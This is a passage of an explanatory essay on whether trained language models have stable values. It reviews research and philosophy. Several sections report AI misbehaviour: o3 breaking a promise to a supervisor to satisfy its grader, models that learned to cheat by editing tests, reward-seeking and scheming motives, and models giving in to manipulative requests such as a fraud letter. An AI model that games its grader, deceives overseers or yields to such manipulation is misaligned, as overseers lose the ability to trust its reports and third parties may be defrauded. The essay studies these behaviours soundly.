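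Changing only this belief would have been ambiguous. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain style of code might infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure, for any feature f, is

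grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party does not − rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader does not

If 70 percent of the first copy's programs used double quotation marks and 30 percent of the second copy's did, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its leadership rather than the grader would have a negative gap.

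Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three coding style issues and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The tests required training 36 separate copies of each version.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The gaps between the other parties stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to everyone's wishes. The increase was clear on some tasks but small or uncertain on others.

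The researchers then ran a test with higher stakes than the one on quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
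|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make it less honest. The opposite belief about the grader made it keep its promise nearly every time, even though the documents in that case said that leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

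### What the experiment shows about motive

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the grader and leadership copies, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think the training had not fully overcome the original model's lean towards the grader.

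They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain the increase. For the first model at least, learning to cheat seems to have come with a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

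These results are hard to explain if training only builds habits. A fixed habit of using single quotation marks would not reverse when a model learns a new fact about its grader. The late version of o3 must have represented what its grader would reward and used that to choose what to write. Its honesty in the promise test depended heavily on whether it believed honesty would be rewarded.

But the study doesn't refute Turner's prediction, which was about whether a model would choose reward over doing its task. In the promise test, the model that broke its word to please its grader also finished its task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, includes an example closer to what he had in mind. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model answered 4. However, this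 was a single example chosen for illustration, and the model didn't try to tamper with the reward.

Caution is also warranted because the trend comes from one training run of one model, without the safety training a released chatbot would have had, and mostly from short coding tasks. The researchers had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked, so finding no gap in a new model might only mean that the documents had failed to change its beliefs. Training on the documents could also have altered the model in unintended ways. Differences in how convincing the documents were might exaggerate the grader's influence overall, but they would not easily explain why that influence grew between versions trained on the same documents.

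The method also doesn't show why a model cares what its grader thinks. As Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, a model that values approval for its own sake and a schemer that wants approval to pursue some other goal later would both have a large gap. To tell them apart, researchers would need to test the model in situations where pleasing the grader reduces its later influence, as in the honest tests that Mallen and Shlegeris describe.

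## Do trained models show stable values when tested?

If a trained model has values, they should make its behaviour predictable. Its priorities should stay the same when someone rewords a question, changes the answer format or the task, or raises the stakes. Researchers can test this without knowing the motive behind the behaviour.

A model can have stable values and still change its answers between situations. A person who values both honesty and kindness may put kindness first at a funeral and honesty first in an audit. A change is more troubling when it results from something unrelated to the values involved, such as the order of the options.

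### Fitting a utility to a model's choices

The strongest evidence for stability comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which one they would prefer, allowing them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and in both orders, then averaged the results.

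To turn the choices into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each outcome x an average utility m(x) and a variance v(x), which measures how much that utility fluctuates. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (m(x) − m(y)) / √(v(x) + v(y)) )

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x 84 percent of the time. If each variance is 2, the prediction falls to 69 percent. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

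Preferences are "coherent" in this study if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means the model has a definite attitude to every pair of options, and transitivity means that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. Coherence doesn't require good values, since a consistently cruel person has coherent preferences too.

Larger models were more coherent. They chose more decisively, and a single set of utilities better predicted their choices on pairs not used to fit it. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, compared with the quarter expected from coin flips. This result is more informative than the existence of an implicit reward, because a model choosing at random would have failed this test, while every policy that meets a weak condition has an implicit reward.

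The utilities also predicted some answers outside the A-or-B format. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. The utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini changed little when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long stretches of unrelated code.

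Some of the preferences were alarming. The researchers fitted a curve of the form a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

### A stable core outside the human range

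In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also reported a stable core of values in advanced models. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, using 625 scenarios, and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They scored both sets of answers on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, tradition, benevolence and stimulation.

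A model's answers varied around a centre from one query to the next. The centres of advanced models from different companies were close together, but well away from the human average. Closed models, whose weights are not public, were an average distance of 0.98 from it, compared with a human baseline of 0.53. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Most of the leading models resembled a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Only about a tenth of the survey's respondents were of this type.

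Zhang and colleagues describe the core as highly concentrated because 11 of the 21 sampled models varied less than the population of any country. But a country's variation comes from differences between people, while a model's comes from asking one system many times. A single person answering repeatedly would also vary less than a country. It is more surprising that the other ten models varied as much as some national populations, although the researchers had deliberately varied the scenarios.

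Some values in the core were more stable than others. Scenarios that added pressure from social norms significantly shifted eight of the ten values, and those about social hierarchy shifted six, while benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) changed little. Successive releases in one model family also had different value profiles. The finding is therefore evidence that some values are stable within a particular version, but it gives little reason to expect the next version to share them.

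### Changing the form of the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values. The first is that the results don't depend on trivial features of the survey. The second is that a model's agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. The third is that a prompt can make a model answer as people from a given culture would. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

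To test the first assumption, they used 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, and separately changed whether the model had to reply with a number or with the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A researcher could therefore mistake the effect of a survey's format for a cultural difference.

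They also tested preferences that the models did not state directly. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in pairs, where one letter expressed, for example, individualism and the other collectivism. The models judged 600 pairs covering six cultural dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating produced a statistically significant shift on three of the six dimensions. Telling the model it was a career coach or job applicant instead of a hiring manager also did so on three, and changing the number of points on the rating scale did so on five.

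The sizes of some of these shifts are less certain than their existence. The study calculates size by multiplying each condition's average by that condition's share of the sample and then subtracting, so two conditions with equal averages can appear to differ if one has more ratings. The significance tests don't have this problem.

To test the second assumption, Khan and colleagues had models answer a values survey as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on one or two cultural dimensions matched the grouping based on all six little better than chance. The same was true of real people's answers, so the problem is as much with the surveys as with the models.

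The tests gave less support to the third assumption. When the models tried to answer as people from particular countries, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. Both ratios may be too high, because the human figures are population averages, and averages usually lie closer together than individual answers do.

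### Allowing a model to have no preference

Khan and colleagues also retested the finding that GPT-4o valued lives differently by nationality. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, and on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. Its answers on the four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, but on the five-point scale it chose "no preference" for every pair.

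Mazeika and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. When the models had no strong preference between two options, GPT-4o tended to pick the one labeled A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the one labeled B. They interpreted this as how the models express indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders of the options turns such answers into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predicted other choices better. But many of GPT-4o's choices between countries did not average out to a tie, so some preference remained.

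Both results could be accurate. An employer may sincerely say that nationality makes no difference to him and still favour one nationality when choosing between equally qualified applicants. GPT-4o's neutral answer does not rule out a similar bias, since training might have taught it that neutrality is the acceptable answer. But a small lean that appears only in forced choices is weak evidence that the model would sacrifice ten people for one.

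Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show in concrete choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the two in models using 23 general questions, each paired with specific scenarios. One question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the paired scenarios, the model controlled a car that could swerve to save five pedestrians but would hit one other person in one version and two in another.

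The share of answers favouring a principle differed between the general questions and the scenarios by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But some of the pairs are poor tests of consistency. Someone can accept one death to save five people but reject two deaths without contradicting herself. Another general question asked whether models should avoid gender stereotypes, but its scenarios made the model choose "she" or "he" for a nurse or an engineer, with no neutral option.

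Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, showed how much the available answers matter. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. To measure stated preferences, they had each model compare the values in the abstract, two at a time. To measure revealed preferences, they had it choose between actions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. They then ranked the values by each method and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

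| Answers allowed when stating values | Answers allowed in dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two values | One of the two actions | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Also "equal" or "depends" | One of the two actions | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Also "equal" or "depends" | Also "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

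The improvement in the second row is understandable. "Depends" is a sensible answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, so a model forced to choose may answer almost arbitrarily, and those answers affect its ranking. Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers and excluded them from the ranking, which left only the comparisons on which the model took a side.

This also limits what the 0.7 shows. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that gave neutral answers 80 percent of the time would have only 24 comparisons left to determine its ranking. In the third row, many models answered the dilemmas neutrally so often that little remained to correlate, so the low figures there don't show that the models acted against their stated values. We would expect such figures if many of the models' preferences were weak, dependent on details, or missing altogether, like the preferential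 gaps Zhi-Xuan and colleagues described in people.

Reminding the models of their stated values did not reliably make them act on those values. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's ranking into its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, and gave it the dilemmas again. A few small models became more consistent with their rankings, but many became less consistent, including all the Claude models tested.

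### Putting the same choice inside a task

Most robustness tests change the wording around a question, but the model's task is still to report a preference. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* by having five models make the same choices either with no further context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They collected more than 1.2 million choices.

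In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as their "vibes", how interesting their culture is and how democratic they are. For each model and trait, the researchers then compared the model's choices between every pair of contexts, making 300 comparisons in all. The choices differed significantly in 37 percent of these, while chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least.

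In a second experiment, they refitted utilities for 50 outcomes in each context. Broad categories of outcome stayed in much the same order, but the order within categories changed considerably. The number of lives in one region that equalled one life in another changed by a median factor of 2.47, which would turn a ratio of ten to one into about 25 to one or four to one. Rewording the prompt or adjusting the randomness of the model's answers had far smaller effects.

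The large changes in exchange rates partly reflect how the rates are calculated. If two countries' curves have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their b values. With a equal to 0.5, a change of only 0.45 in d multiplies the rate by about 2.5. The utilities in the original study ranged roughly from −3 to 3, so a modest shift in preference can look like a large change in how much the model values a life. This is a good reason not to treat any single exchange rate as a fact about a model.

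A model's values might stay the same even when its answers change with context. When it writes a Reddit post, it may be choosing what suits Reddit, as a speechwriter chooses what suits a client. This would explain why a more capable model was more sensitive to context. But the test with no context is also a setting, in which the model writes what suits a questionnaire, so the results give no reason to treat those answers alone as the model's own values.

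Asking for longer answers can also change a model's apparent priorities. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave models everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who helps himself to your food. They inferred each model's values once from its short decisions and again from longer answers, in which it had to list 5, 10 or 20 arguments with the most important first. The two sets of values were only weakly correlated, and training the models to follow instructions made them modestly more consistent. These models had about 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones might be more consistent.

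### Do preferred outcomes make models work harder?

People who care about something often work to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do the same. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models and again found coherent preferences. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices.

They then told the models that they were competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, translation or report on a technical failure. If a model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work done for preferred outcomes won 51.2 percent of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance.

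When the prompt urged the models to make a strong effort, their work won 76.8 percent of the time, which shows they had room to improve. They also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against work with no sponsor.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model in other tasks. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a model's goals from its utilities, but it doesn't show that the models have no values. A good translator works equally hard whichever charity her client supports, and a company might want a chatbot to do the same. The test measured only writing quality, and a preference could still affect which action an agent takes.

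### The same model with different software

Agents also have to choose between values as they work. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments. It used 4 harnesses, the software that lets a model act as an agent by giving it tools, passing it the results and letting it take further steps. Each task contained an unstated conflict between two values. Another model scored how far the agent's actions served each value, using criteria that psychologists had checked, and the researchers used these scores to rank the values.

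The 14 models had similar value rankings when they used the same simple harness. On one list of 14 values from everyday life, privacy came last or second to last for 13 of the models, and family loyalty came first or second for ten. On a list of five moral concerns, either care or loyalty came first for 11 models. Dong and colleagues found exceptions, such as a small GPT model that put care last, but the overall agreement is evidence that the models' choices were not simply random.

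The same model could still show different priorities when answering multiple-choice questions than when acting as an agent. Dong and colleagues also tested three of the models in all four harnesses and found that their priorities changed with the harness. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved from the simple harness to one called OpenClaw, conformity rose from seventh to second among its values.

The effects also differed between models. The Codex harness lowered GPT-5.4's closed-mindedness score from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67. A developer therefore can't measure a harness's effect on one model and subtract it from the results for another.

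Added instructions also changed the agents' priorities. Dong and colleagues gave each of the three agents a new order for the five moral concerns, chosen to differ as much as possible from its usual one. With an ordinary prompt, the agents put an average of 1.3 concerns in their intended places, little better than the average of 1 expected from a random order. With a "skill", a set of instructions built into the harness, they put 3.7 in place. That figure uses the best harness for each agent, so a developer who had to choose a harness in advance might get a lower one.

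The finding that "Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives conformity low priority" was true in one harness and false in another, so a claim about a model's values may hold only for a particular harness. Switching harness does not change the network's policy in the strict sense, because that policy already specifies a probability for every answer to every possible input. The harness changes which inputs the network receives and what its outputs do. Users deal with the combined policy of the model, its instructions and its harness, so developers need to test that combination.

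### Can models identify what drives their choices?

Testing a model's values would be easier if the model could report them accurately. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared models' explanations with the pattern of their choices. They tested four model families, each with and without extended reasoning. In one set of problems, a model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. It then said which attribute had mattered most.

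The researchers estimated from earlier choices how much weight each model gave to each attribute. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two drugs on that attribute. Suppose a model's weights are 1 for efficacy and 0.8 for safety, and drug A is one level better on efficacy while drug B is two levels better on safety. Efficacy then contributes 1 towards A and safety contributes 1.6 towards B, so the method predicts that the model will choose B, mainly because of safety.

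Across problems about drugs, public policy and software, this method predicted 80.4 percent of new choices. But the attribute the model named matched the main one identified by the method only 61.0 percent of the time. Mismatches were more common when the two largest contributions were nearly equal (42 percent of cases) than when one was clearly the largest (11 percent).

The method's weights are estimates, so Freedman and Toni also checked 314 cases in which the method and the model disagreed. Removing the attribute identified by the method changed the model's choice 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for the attribute the model had named. The models' reports were still far from random. When the researchers included an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models almost never named it.

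A model's account of its values is therefore some evidence about them, but its choices are better evidence. The test problems were artificial, and the accuracy of a model's reports might be higher or lower for decisions that people care about.

### Would people pass the same tests?

People would fail some of these tests too, so having values can't require perfect consistency. Khan and colleagues based several of their changes on research showing that the design of a rating scale, or the need to justify an answer, can affect human judgements. Gu and colleagues point out that economists have long found differences between people's stated preferences and their choices.

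The studies don't show whether models are less stable than people, because researchers rarely gave people the same tests. Khan and colleagues compared the effect of reversing the answer options with the differences between countries, but did not measure how much the reversal would change people's answers. A direct comparison would give the same people every version of the survey.

Testing conditions may also make models look less consistent than they would be in use. Gu and colleagues started a new session for each prompt because models tended to keep their answers consistent within a conversation. This made the answers independent, but it removed a source of consistency that people normally have, since a person usually remembers what she said earlier and may try to stick to it. But a company may run a model in millions of separate conversations, and consistency within one does not guarantee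 that the model will answer the same way in the next.

### Would stable values be human values?

A model that passed every test would have stable values, but they might not be human ones. It could consistently prefer its own wellbeing to a person's, for example, which would make it more predictable but not more humane. In the comparison with the World Values Survey, the models with the most stable profiles were often far from the human average. GPT-4.1 varied little, but its distance from that average was almost twice the human baseline.

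The similarity between models is not evidence of human values either. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models have similar utilities because companies train them on much of the same text. People wrote most of that text, but it represents some people far more than others, and later training changes what the models take from it. The 14 models may therefore be similar more because they share training text than because each independently learned what people value.

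Showing that a model's values are human requires comparing them with people's, and the choice of people matters. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. A larger Llama model had answered for the assembly's members, using profiles drawn from US census data, so the small model had learned the larger model's predictions of what Americans would prefer.

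## Is it right to say that a policy has values at all?

Even if a policy's behaviour were perfectly stable, whether it has values would still be an open philosophical question. A policy is only a rule for choosing outputs, while values ordinarily belong to someone who cares about things. A thermostat also follows a rule, but few people would say it values warmth.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a letter persuading pensioners to move their savings into an account he controls, and the chatbot refuses. Whether it values honesty, or the pensioners' welfare, depends partly on what it means to have a value. Philosophers disagreed about that long before chatbots existed. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces today's disputes about language models to older ones about language and cognition.

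### Attributing values in order to predict

The least demanding approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes his "intentional stance" as treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals. For some systems, this is the most effective way to predict and explain what they do. Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system for which this strategy reliably works.

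A filter that blocks any message containing the word "scam" lets the pensioner letter through, because the word never appears in it. If we had said the filter valued honesty, we would have wrongly expected it to block the letter. If we say the chatbot values honesty, we would expect it to refuse a reworded request too, and perhaps to help with a leaflet warning pensioners about such letters. If it does both, we have predicted behaviour that we could not have predicted from a list of banned words.

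How far the description holds is then an empirical question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the intentional stance is often useful for language models, but warns that their beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals. A model may also treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If the user presents the letter as a scene in a crime novel, the prediction that the chatbot will refuse may be wrong.

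Critics think predictive success is too easy to achieve to show that a system has values. Paul de Font-Reaulx, in *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2026), calls states attributed in this way "as-if" mental states, and points out that we also say a car doesn't "want" to start. In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Simon Goldstein rejected the label. He argued that geologists believe in tectonic plates because plates are part of the best theory of the geological data, and that beliefs and desires likewise exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour. The car fails this test because a flat battery explains its behaviour better than a desire does.

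Some philosophers set the dispute aside. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says a system has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has them. We could likewise say that the chatbot has a quasi-value of honesty. Engineers could then discuss what the chatbot will do without first agreeing on a theory of mind, as long as nobody takes "quasi" to mean that the chatbot has been shown to lack real values.

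### Wanting to want something

A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish she didn't. *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), by the philosopher David Lewis, defines valuing something as desiring to desire it. On this account, she desires the cigarette but doesn't value it. Lewis then defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He recognises that this leaves several questions open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

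Whether this applies to the chatbot depends on what desires are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the action-based theory as the most widely held. On this theory, Nora desires tea if she is disposed to get herself some, even if she has no pleasant feelings about it. A chatbot that avoids helping with fraud in many different situations might therefore desire not to help with it.

For Lewis, the chatbot would also have to want to have that desire. Writing "I'm glad I care about honesty" is weak evidence of this, because a model can learn to write such sentences from human text. A better test would be to let the chatbot choose training examples for its successor and see whether it keeps the ones that teach a model to refuse fraud. Even then, it might keep them only because it expects the company to approve. A model that wanted to keep its present desires might also resist correction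 when those desires were bad.

*Desire* (Schroeder, 2006) describes two main rivals to the action-based theory of desire. One makes pleasure essential to desire, and the other makes openness to reward-based learning essential. Applying the first to a chatbot would require knowing whether it can feel pleasure, and nobody knows that. The second fits a model during reinforcement learning better than after its release, when its weights are usually fixed. The chatbot might therefore desire to avoid fraud on one theory and not on another, though its behaviour is the same.

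### What causes the refusal

Some philosophers care more about why a system acts than about what it does. On their view, the chatbot values honesty only if something inside it represents honesty and helps to cause the refusal. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a traveller's intention to go to Tokyo. The intention represents Tokyo and causes her to board one plane rather than another.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents meet a version of this requirement associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A language agent combines a language model with software that stores its plans and observations as sentences. These sentences have meanings and directly affect what the agent does. If we deleted "never help anyone commit fraud" from the agent's memory and it then wrote the letter, that would show the sentence had helped cause its earlier refusals.

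But a clerk who follows her employer's rulebook doesn't necessarily value everything in it. She may refuse to process a suspicious payment only because the rules forbid it. A stored sentence can therefore have the right meaning and effect without being the agent's own value. The evidence that the agent holds the value would be stronger if it applied the sentence sensibly to cases the writer hadn't considered, or kept refusing after the sentence was gone.

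A chatbot without such a memory may still have relevant states in its network. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have robust dispositions to act. The experiments that added or removed moral directions in a network's activity provide some of the causal evidence. In the fraud case, researchers would need to show that removing a direction for honesty makes the chatbot write the letter but still refuse requests that are objectionable for other reasons.

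De Font-Reaulx thinks models are developing something like functional states, but doubts that the ones found so far are very informative. If a model has learned the concept of stress from text, it isn't surprising that activating the concept produces stressed behaviour. Activating the concept of honesty could likewise produce honest behaviour, just as thinking hard about honesty may help an actor play an honest man more convincingly.

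Even good causal evidence wouldn't convince everyone that a policy has values. *AI Wellbeing* concedes that a psychofunctionalist, who defines mental states by the roles that scientific psychology finds for them in humans, may deny that systems built so differently from humans have desires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words have no literal meaning because the model can't plausibly have the intentions that meaning requires. If so, a model's output "I won't help you deceive people" doesn't express a value or anything else.

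*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two common arguments against minds in language models, one that their humanlike behaviour breaks down in new situations and the other that this behaviour can be explained without mentioning mental states. It finds both challenging but neither decisive. It concludes that our everyday practice of attributing mental states gives some reason to attribute them to models, though further evidence can defeat that reason. On this approach, the refusal is a reason to say that the chatbot values honesty, and discovering that it refuses every letter addressed to pensioners would be a reason to stop saying so.

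### Can a model weigh one norm against another?

Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that the usual training gives models only shallow dispositions. According to Millière, an ordinary language model has no process for weighing conflicting norms, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so the prompt's wording determines which disposition the model acts on.

Suppose a model compares how strongly a prompt suggests harm with how strongly it suggests that help is needed. A plain request for a fraudulent letter scores 3 for harm and 1 for need, so the model refuses. The user then claims to be training bank staff to spot fraud and says the course starts in an hour. The harm score falls to 2 and the need score rises to 3, so the model writes the letter, even though the user could still send it to pensioners.

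People fall for similar tricks. A fraudster may phone an employee, pose as a colleague with an urgent deadline and ask for confidential files. But the employee can stop and consider what would happen if the caller were lying, or whether she could help without breaking the rules. Millière thinks this ability to deliberate makes people much harder to manipulate than language models, though time pressure and stress can prevent them from using it.

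For Millière, a reasoning model's plausible chain of thought is not enough, even if it seems to supply what was missing. A model should detect conflicts between norms (including unfamiliar ones), judge how relevant and serious each norm is in the situation, resolve the conflict in a principled way, and act on the result. In his tests, DeepSeek's R1 model sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and produced the harmful material anyway.

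OpenAI's o1 resisted attacks better than the ordinary model GPT-4o on one benchmark, but still failed against 28 percent of attacks that used the most effective techniques. On a public testing platform, attacks succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained o1 using deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to refer to written safety policies in its reasoning before a second model judges the result. This training made o1 less likely to assist with harmful requests and less likely to refuse legitimate ones. Millière calls the method promising but not a solution.

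These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates don't describe the models of late 2026. In the later experiment, o3 kept or broke a promise depending on what it believed its grader rewarded. This shows that a reasoning model can adapt its choice to a consideration it learned about separately. But the consideration was reward, and weighing what will score well is different from weighing honesty against helpfulness.

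Millière's argument also supports a narrower conclusion than "models have no values". He defines alignment in terms of behaviour to avoid deciding what it would take for a system to have moral values. An honest clerk can value confidentiality and still be tricked by an urgent phone call, and someone can value honesty without having to deliberate about whether to defraud a pensioner. If a model is easy to manipulate, that is a strong reason not to rely on its values, but weaker evidence that it has none.

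### Endless rules that fit the same tests

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan writes that we can never know whether a model has learned a "misaligned" version of its goals until it misbehaves, and that safety testing can at best create an illusion of success. He set out the proof in a longer 2024 paper.

A chatbot that has so far refused every request to help with fraud may have learned to refuse all such requests. It may instead have learned to refuse them until 1 January 2030 and then help, and there is a similar rule for every later date. All of these rules fit every test anyone has run. Arvan argues that examining the network doesn't solve the problem, because researchers must also interpret what they find there from a limited set of observations.

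Bayes' theorem shows what is right about this. Comparing the plain rule with any one of the dated rules,

odds after testing = odds before testing × P(results | plain rule) / P(results | dated rule)

Both rules predict the same results, so the fraction equals 1 and testing doesn't change the odds. But the dated rules can still be unlikely, even though there are infinitely many of them. Suppose we initially give the plain rule a probability of 90 percent, the first dated rule 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, halving each time. Together, the dated rules then have a probability of only 10 percent.

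The argument would also apply to people. A woman who has been honest for seventy years has behaved exactly like someone who will stop being honest next week, but we don't conclude that nobody can know whether she values honesty. If finite evidence can tell us about her values, then the fact that other rules also fit the chatbot's behavior doesn't by itself show that we know nothing about its values.

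The forum post *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* applies the same objection to gravity, since everything observed so far also fits a theory in which gravity stops working in 2030. The post replies that simple explanations are a safe guide to nature but not to language models, whose learning algorithms can have complex unintended consequences when conditions change.

This reply has some merit. We know other people partly because we share their biology and much of their upbringing, which we don't share with a chatbot. The o3 experiment also suggests that a trained model could realistically follow a rule such as "be honest when honesty is rewarded". But that rule is realistic because something in training could have produced it. Nothing comparable favours a rule that changes on an arbitrary date, so researchers can concentrate on conditions that a model could detect and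 that training might have made important.

The Live Science headline *If any AI became 'misaligned' then the system would hide it* is a stronger claim than this argument supports. Even if tests can't rule out a hidden rule, it doesn't follow that any model has one, or that every misaligned model would hide its misalignment.

### The model and the characters it plays

So far we have assumed that any values here belong to the model. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan describes a chatbot as playing a role, or more precisely a distribution of characters at once. The model has learned from many people's writing how different kinds of speakers continue a conversation. Further training makes it play a helpful and honest assistant most of the time, but it can still play a swindler. On this view, the assistant character may value honesty even though the model doesn't, just as an actor doesn't acquire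 the values of the person he plays.

Philosophers disagree about whether such characters exist. Jonathan Birch has argued that they are illusory. Platforms such as ChatGPT typically use several models to produce one conversation, and Birch thinks a character can't have a continuous mind if different models supply different parts of it. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) replies that a character's mind was never internal to one model. If a user can make sense of the character throughout the conversation by attributing beliefs and desires to it, it is at least useful to treat them as continuous. The paper presents it as plausible that the character really exists as something with a mind.

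Chalmers thinks that what users talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than as an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Goldstein similarly proposes in a comment that each conversation is its own agent. If they are right, "this chatbot values honesty" is a generalisation about millions of short-lived agents, like "bank clerks value accuracy", and it can be true even if some of those agents don't value honesty.

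This explains some inconsistency that would otherwise count against the claim that a model has values. An assistant that writes a lying swindler into a crime novel at a user's request has not abandoned honesty. But the characters may differ less from one another than the word "role-play" suggests. Zhang and colleagues reported a concentrated core of values in advanced models, as we would expect if training made one character, or a family of similar characters, much more likely than the rest.

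But a developer can't consider only the characters' values. If the swindler in the novel writes a letter that deceives real pensioners, they lose their savings just as they would if the assistant had written it. The policy determines how often each character appears and what it does, so the developer is responsible for more than making the assistant a good character.

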